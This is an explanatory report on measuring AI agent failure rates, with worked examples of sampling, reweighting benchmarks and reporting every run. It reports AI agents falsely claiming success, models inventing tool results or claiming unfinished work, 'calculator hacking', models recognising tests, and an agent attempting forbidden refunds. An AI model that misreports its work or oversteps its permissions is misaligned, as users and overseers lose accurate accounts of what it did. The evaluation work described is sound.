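An agent's own report of failure is also a kind of flag. In a small test by an individual developer, two models each attempted four browser tasks 20 times, and a program checked the page afterwards. The agents reported failure in none of the 160 runs and wrongly claimed success in 91. Someone who relied on their reports would calculate an upper limit of 1.9% for the failure rate, which was actually at least 57%.

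This evidence is limited because it comes from two models, four tasks and test software that nobody else had checked. One of the models honestly reported failure in 18 of 20 additional runs where the test ended its login session partway through. Agents may report obvious interruptions more reliably than subtle mistakes, so a developer shouldn't assume that self-reports always miss failures.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately

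Reviewing every flagged run reveals the detector's false alarms but not the failures it missed. In the example of 1,000 runs, the detector flagged 135, of which 40 had failed. A reviewer who checks only the 135 flagged runs would get the same result whether the other 865 contained 0, 10 or 200 failures. The prevalence of failure across all 1,000 runs would be 4%, 5% or 24%, respectively.

The developer can instead draw a random sample from each group and weight the results by the groups' shares of all runs:

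prevalence = q × (failure rate in the flagged sample) + (1 − q) × (failure rate in the unflagged sample).

Suppose the detector flags 13.5% of 100,000 runs. Reviewers check 200 flagged runs and find 59 failures (29.5%), then check 400 unflagged runs and find five (1.25%). The estimated failure rate is 0.135 × 29.5% + 0.865 × 1.25%, or 5.1%. Dividing the 64 failures by the 600 reviewed runs would give 10.7%, more than twice as high, because the reviewers checked a larger share of the flagged runs.

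The standard error of this estimate is about 0.65 percentage points, roughly what a simple random sample of 1,100 runs would give. Unlike the flag-rate correction, the estimate requires no assumption about the detector's error rates, because the reviewed runs come from deployment. A poor detector makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Even if the reviewers had found no failures among the 400 sampled unflagged runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate for all unflagged runs would have been 0.75%. Missed failures could still have added as much as about 0.65 percentage points to the overall prevalence.

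The same principle works with more than two groups. A sampled run that had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten runs in the estimate. A run with no chance of selection can't be represented at any weight, so even low-scoring runs need some chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for online content. It uses machine learning to guide the sampling and a language model to label the sample, and estimates what share of each day's views go to content that breaks a platform's rules.

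### How Ren and Ahn chose their 107 sessions

Ren and Ahn used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge 107 sessions with the business-analysis agent in more detail. At least one part of their evaluation flagged 55 of them (51%). Execution monitoring, which looks for technical problems such as undelivered answers, flagged only six.

Ren and Ahn deliberately included a larger share of hard sessions than the traffic as a whole contains, so the 51% isn't a prevalence. They weight their estimate of answer quality to correct for this, but the count of 55 is unweighted.

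Not all 55 sessions are confirmed failures. The evaluation had no human labels to check against, and its results depended on the definitions used. On the item asking whether the agent claimed too much, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 53 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 15. After Ren and Ahn removed items on which the models disagreed, flags for breaches of the agent's instructions fell from 63 to 14.

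Execution monitoring missed 49 of the 55 flagged sessions, and 27 were flagged only because of signs of trouble in the conversation, such as users repeating their requests. A developer who counted only technical errors would miss most of the sessions that the broader evaluation flagged in this sample.

The rates for all traffic also come from execution rules and are probably too low. Ren and Ahn checked the rules against the language model's labels. Every failure the rules flagged was also labeled a failure, but the rules caught only 33% of the labeled failures. If that also holds for all turns, the true failure rate is about 11% (3.6%/0.33) instead of 3.6%. This estimate is rough because the check used the same unrepresentative sample.

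Reviewers also need to see the whole run. In the first pass, the evaluators saw a median of only about 6% of the text of a long report. From these excerpts, they judged about 90% of the long reports to be free of contradictions. When the model read 20 of them in full, it found only one free of contradictions.

### Reweighting a benchmark to match deployment

If a benchmark has the same kinds of task as an agent's deployment but in different proportions, the developer can reweight the benchmark results to match the deployment. For example, if an agent fails 40% of coding tasks and 10% of customer-service tasks on the benchmark, the developer can multiply each rate by that kind of task's share of the deployment and add the results to estimate the overall failure rate.

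| | Failure rate | Share of benchmark | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Customer service | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **25%** | **13%** |

The deployed rate is 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 10%, or 13%. This is right only if the tasks within each category are equally difficult in both settings. If customers bring more complicated complaints than the benchmark contains, the real rate will be higher.

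Reweighting benchmark results can't show how often an agent fails at tasks the benchmark lacks. Anthropic found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on its API, with the rest spread across many other fields. If an agent fails 10% of coding tasks and coding makes up half of its work, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Narrowing that range requires testing or reviewing the agent's other work. To estimate a rate per session, a developer would also need each field's share of sessions, because Anthropic measured shares of tool calls.

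A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify recorded interactions as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of interactions from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of production conversations. This makes the assumption behind reweighting less secure, though it doesn't show that the model behaved differently in the tests.

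### Measurements from real traffic

OpenAI measured misbehaviour in production with random samples. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues analysed about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from two weeks in March 2026, all from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent. The rates therefore describe a large part of ChatGPT use, but not OpenAI's agents in general.

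A judge model labelled the final response in each sampled conversation. Per 100,000 responses, it found 259 in which the deployed model claimed to have completed work that it hadn't, and 207 in which it misstated or invented the results of a tool. It also found 35 cases of "calculator hacking", in which the deployed model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The rates per conversation are probably higher, since a conversation can contain several responses.

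OpenAI had previously validated its judges, but Williams and colleagues report the flag rates without correcting for the judges' remaining errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one sound response in 3,000 would produce about 33 false flags per 100,000, nearly enough to account for all the flagged calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues also tried to predict such rates before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and applied the same judges. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of model and behaviour. But they predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Overall, their GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate had not changed from the previous model, although they were better for most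 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

Random samples of this size can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the unequal chances of selection.

Predicting an agent's behaviour in this way is harder because its actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues tried having a language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, and past tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A second model, asked to tell real runs from simulated ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to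 the 50% expected from guessing. Misbehaviour rates in the simulation were also similar to those in the real runs. All of these runs came from OpenAI employees and had the full state of the code available, so rates may differ for customers.

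## What a full report contains and what current standards require

A reader can recalculate a success rate under a different rule only if the evaluator has published the counts behind it. A few short tables are enough to report these counts for the ledger of 1,000 runs. The report below includes some invented details that aren't in the ledger.

### A report on the 1,000 runs

The report first identifies the model, the harness, the benchmark version and the agent's permissions. It then states the budget. In this case the evaluator ran each of 200 tasks five times, with a 30-minute limit per run, and told the agent about the limit.

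Next, the report shows what happened to the runs, from plan to verdict. This part is modelled on the flow diagram in CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised clinical trials. That diagram shows how many people enrolled, received each treatment, stayed in the trial and entered the analysis, and an agent evaluation can use a simpler version.

| Stage | Runs | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
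| Planned | 1,020 | 20, on four tasks whose known correct solution no longer worked |
| Launched | 1,000 | 100 crashed |
| Scored | 900 | |

Another table shows how the launched runs ended. Each run belongs to exactly one row, so the rows add up to 1,000.

| How the run ended | Runs | Passed | Failed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished | 700 | 520 | 180 | 0 |
| It reached the 30-minute limit | 120 | 12 | 108 | 0 |
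| It abstained | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A permission block stopped it | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| It crashed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **532** | **368** | **100** |

Events during a run, such as blocked actions, need a separate count. In the hotel example, the report would add that the agent attempted a forbidden refund in 40 runs and that 10 of these refunds went through.

The evaluator also sets the rules for exclusions, reruns and unusual verdicts before the first run, and publishes them with the number of runs each rule affected.

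| Rule | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| Withdraw a task before launch if its known correct solution fails | 20 |
| Grade whatever state the agent leaves at the time limit | 120 |
| Score cheating as failure | 6, all among the 180 finished runs that failed |
| Rerun a crashed run once if it stopped before the agent's first action | 70 |
| Leave all other crashed runs unscored | 30 |

Three rates cover the main uses of the results. The first two keep to the original launches.

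| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success over all launched runs | 532 / 1,000 | 53.2% |
| Success over scored runs | 532 / 900 | 59.1% |
| Correct abstention on the 10 impossible tasks | 30 / 50 | 60.0% |

The report lists the reruns separately. Suppose all 70 received a score and 42 passed. The success rate over scored runs is then 574/970, or 59.2%. The original runs crashed before the agent had done anything, so replacing them doesn't introduce rerun bias. The reruns also narrow the bounds on what the success rate would have been without crashes, from 53.2–63.2% to 57.4–60.4%.

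### Intervals for repeated runs

If the evaluator treated the 1,000 runs as independent, the 95% interval for the 53.2% would extend about 3.1 percentage points either side. But five runs on one task tend to end the same way. A simple correction is to average the five results for each task and treat the 200 averages as the data. If their standard deviation is 0.39, the standard error is 0.39/√200, or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 47.8% to 58.6%.

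This interval describes how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. A different interval is needed to describe how well it does on these 200 tasks alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity *generalized accuracy* and the second *benchmark accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

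Both intervals can be calculated from the same runs. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.532 × 0.468, or 0.249, which is the sum of the variance between tasks, B, and the variance between runs on the same task, W. The variance of the five-run averages is 0.39², or 0.152, which equals B + W/5. Solving the two equations gives W = 0.121 and B = 0.128. When the tasks are fixed, only W contributes to the standard error, which is √(0.121/1,000), or 1.1 points, and the interval is 51.0% to 55.4%.

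The naive interval is therefore too narrow for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. These give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical validity, but answered individual table questions more consistently. The evidence comes from 22 AI models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well the method works for agents.

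None of these intervals accounts for the unscored runs. A cautious reader can widen both bounds by the sampling error. With the data from before the reruns, this gives a range of about 48% to 69% for the success rate on similar tasks if nothing had crashed, assuming a similar spread between tasks at the upper bound.

### What current guidance asks for

NIST's main guidance on running benchmarks is AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agent systems. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. Adoption is voluntary. Comments closed on March 31, and NIST appears not to have published a final version by early October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through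 CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI, the NIST centre that wrote the draft, has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and should qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts (trajectories, in the case of agents) as an emerging practice. It treats the choice of how many times to run each item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

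The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in their study of 14 models, want NIST to go further on repeated runs. They argue that repetition should be a basic requirement for evaluations, and they want reports to show how much results vary between runs on the same task. For the 1,000 runs, this would mean publishing how many tasks the agent passed five times, four times and so on, which readers can't work out from the overall rate of 53.2%.

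The researchers also found that grading errors can distort measures of how well an agent predicts its own success more than they distort accuracy. An agent that solves a task and is confident in its answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, these scores improved for almost every agent. A report that includes such scores therefore needs to list the tasks with grading errors, even if they hardly affect the success rate.

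However, the comment doesn't discuss how to count crashed or excluded runs. It does recommend causing faults on purpose, such as failed tool calls, to test whether an agent copes with them. Evaluators who do this have to label the planned faults so that readers can distinguish them from accidental failures of the test setup.

The most detailed advice on keeping records is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026 for independent evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. It advises evaluators to:

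- keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, along with the logs of any judge model;
- record the model version, provider, code version and settings;
- label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test;
- read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs, and sort the failures into categories;
- document each problem, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they changed.

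Without labels that distinguish final runs from debugging runs, someone can later remove an inconvenient crash from the denominator by calling it a debugging run. Passes need review as well as failures. The network separately recommends automated searches for cheating, which can find undeserved passes.

The guide excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope, although the network says that many of the guide's practices apply to agent evaluations. It doesn't include a rule for scoring crashes or a recommendation that evaluators publish the number of runs they launched. An evaluator could therefore keep every log and still publish the 59.1% without mentioning the 100 crashes.

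For agents, the network refers evaluators to the NIST draft, an example protocol from METR, Princeton's research on reliability, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The paper addresses people who build benchmarks, but many of the decisions in the tables above belong to the people who run them. Someone building a benchmark can't know, for example, how many runs will crash on another organisation's servers.

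NIST's newer draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), explicitly covers agents and proposes a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026, and this guidance isn't final either.

### How much published evaluations disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scores the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or programming benchmarks. Each paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none in each of five fields: the exact benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, and the papers for the older benchmarks averaged 0.66.

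| Field | Agent papers (8) | Older benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

To get full marks for failures, a paper had to name the categories, give a count for each and show which tasks or groups of tasks they came from. Only one agent paper, AgentBench, did so. It tests models in eight environments and reports how often runs completed, exceeded the model's context limit, reached the limit on turns, or ended because of an invalid format or action. Three other agent papers received half marks and four received none.

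Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores don't support their suggestion that the harness field, which applies only to agents, pulls down the agent papers' average. The average for that field is 0.44, so removing it lowers the agent papers' overall average slightly, to 0.36. The low scores for cost and failures account for more of the gap.

The audit is small, and one person did the scoring in a single pass. Some scores could easily have been different. The SWE-bench paper says that its models always chose the most likely next token and made one attempt per problem. It received 0.5 for model settings, while AgentBench received 1 for similar information.

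Missing text also affects the results. For two of the agent papers, the auditor used only the abstract and code repository because the full paper didn't load online. Both received 0 for their breakdown of failures. If both contain a full breakdown, the average for that field should be 0.56 instead of 0.31. The audit also doesn't account for all of its own papers. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi planned to score 15 and scored 12, but they identify only two of the three they dropped.

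These are also papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them several years old, so later reports on the same benchmarks may disclose more. Bouke's larger audit of safety evaluations covers more recent work, and most of those evaluations didn't separate running out of budget from failure.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a tool that combines public records of evaluations and applied it to 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the limit on output length. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the tool checks for.

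The settings this survey checks concern how the model generates text, so it doesn't measure how often evaluators leave out crashes or timeouts. It does show that readers can rarely compare two parties' results on the same test, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different rules for counting runs could explain some of these differences, but so could different prompts, harnesses or model versions, and the published records usually don't contain enough information to tell.

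Among results that both a developer and a third party had reported, the developers' records contained none of the reproducibility settings, compared with 16.6% for the third parties.

### Different denominators in one evaluation

*Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of reporting separate denominators. Three agents each received 62 tasks, so 186 records were expected. For each agent, the paper reports how many records were expected, how many contained the necessary evidence, how many passed the checks before scoring, and how many received a score. Across the three agents, each of these four counts totals 186.

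They then report problems with the evaluation separately from problems with the agents. Before scoring, they checked that each record had the right inputs, reference information and evidence, and afterwards they checked the grading. Two judge models scored the parts of a task that required interpretation, and substantial disagreements were sent to experts.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
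| Records that received a score | 186 / 186 | 100% |
| Records with wrong or missing inputs | 0 / 186 | 0% |
| Records with faulty reference information | 35 / 186 | 18.8% |
| Records with missing or inconsistent evidence | 28 / 186 | 15.1% |
| Records with faulty grading | 90 / 186 | 48.4% |
| Paired judgments referred for review | 236 / 484 | 48.8% |
| Referred judgments resolved | 236 / 236 | 100% |

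The 48.4% rate is a share of whole records, while the 48.8% rate is a share of pairs of judgments on a single aspect of a record, such as the quality of its evidence. A referral doesn't mean that either judgment was wrong.

The first row shows that 100% of records were scored after repairs, but a reader who saw only that figure would miss how much correction the evaluation needed. One record can have several faults, so adding the rows doesn't give the number of records with at least one fault. That number must be between 90 and 153, or 48% to 82% of all records.

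The expert adjustments also reduced the lead of an agent called DSH over OpenClaw from 1.83 points to 0.76 on a 100-point scale. Tian and colleagues publish these adjustments only as a total for each agent, so readers can't see which tasks' scores changed. They also don't say how many faults they fixed by rerunning an agent. If they reported both and ran each task more than once, their tables would come close to a full report.

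### Cost, confidentiality, simplicity and comparability

Full reporting takes work, and independent evaluators often have little money. Counting runs adds little work, because the harness already tracks when a run starts and how it ends. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source harnesses that save a standard record after each run. Their template has fields for refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong final states, but not for reruns or blocked actions. A run that crashes may also never reach the code that saves the record. A safer design creates the record at launch and fills in the ending later, so a crashed run leaves an incomplete entry instead of none.

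Repeated runs and careful reading of trajectories cost money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. The counts and the crash logs seem the best place to start. Reading 100 crash logs at five minutes each takes about eight hours. In the example, that work plus 70 reruns reduces the uncertainty due to missing runs from ten percentage points to three.

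Confidentiality is a stronger reason to publish less. Trajectories can contain customers' data, methods of attacking software, or answers that would spoil the benchmark for future models. But researchers at Princeton University argue that meaningful safety analysis requires releasing transcripts. In their own study, they learned from the transcripts, not the final scores, that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

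But an evaluator can account for every run without publishing its trajectory. A table with one row per run needs only a task code, how the run ended, the verdict, the resources used and whether the run was a rerun. From 1,000 rows, a reader can recalculate every success rate above and the intervals by task. The reader still has to trust the evaluator's labels, for instance that a crash happened before the agent's first action. An outside reviewer could confidentially check the labels against a random sample of trajectories. If the reviewer reads 59 trajectories and finds no wrong label, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of wrong labels is about 5%.

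A report should have a headline rate, because most readers want one number and a buyer comparing 20 agents can't study 20 flow diagrams. The rate should appear with its denominator. "The agent passed 532 of 1,000 launched runs, and 100 runs crashed without a score" is short enough for a leaderboard or a press release. The evaluator should choose how to calculate the rate before seeing the results and use the same method for every agent. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that leaderboards also show what each entry discloses and group the entries that used the same benchmark and harness.

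Changing the denominator can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose last year's report gave a success rate of 59% over scored runs. If this year's report gives only the 53.2% over all launched runs, the agent seems to have got worse, although its rate over scored runs is 59.1%. Evaluators can publish both rates for as long as people need the comparison, since both come from the same table of endings.

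This doesn't work for every change. If the old evaluation told the agent it had 15 minutes, for example, a fair comparison would require new runs with that limit. And if last year's report didn't say which runs it counted, keeping the same headline format wouldn't make the two scores comparable.
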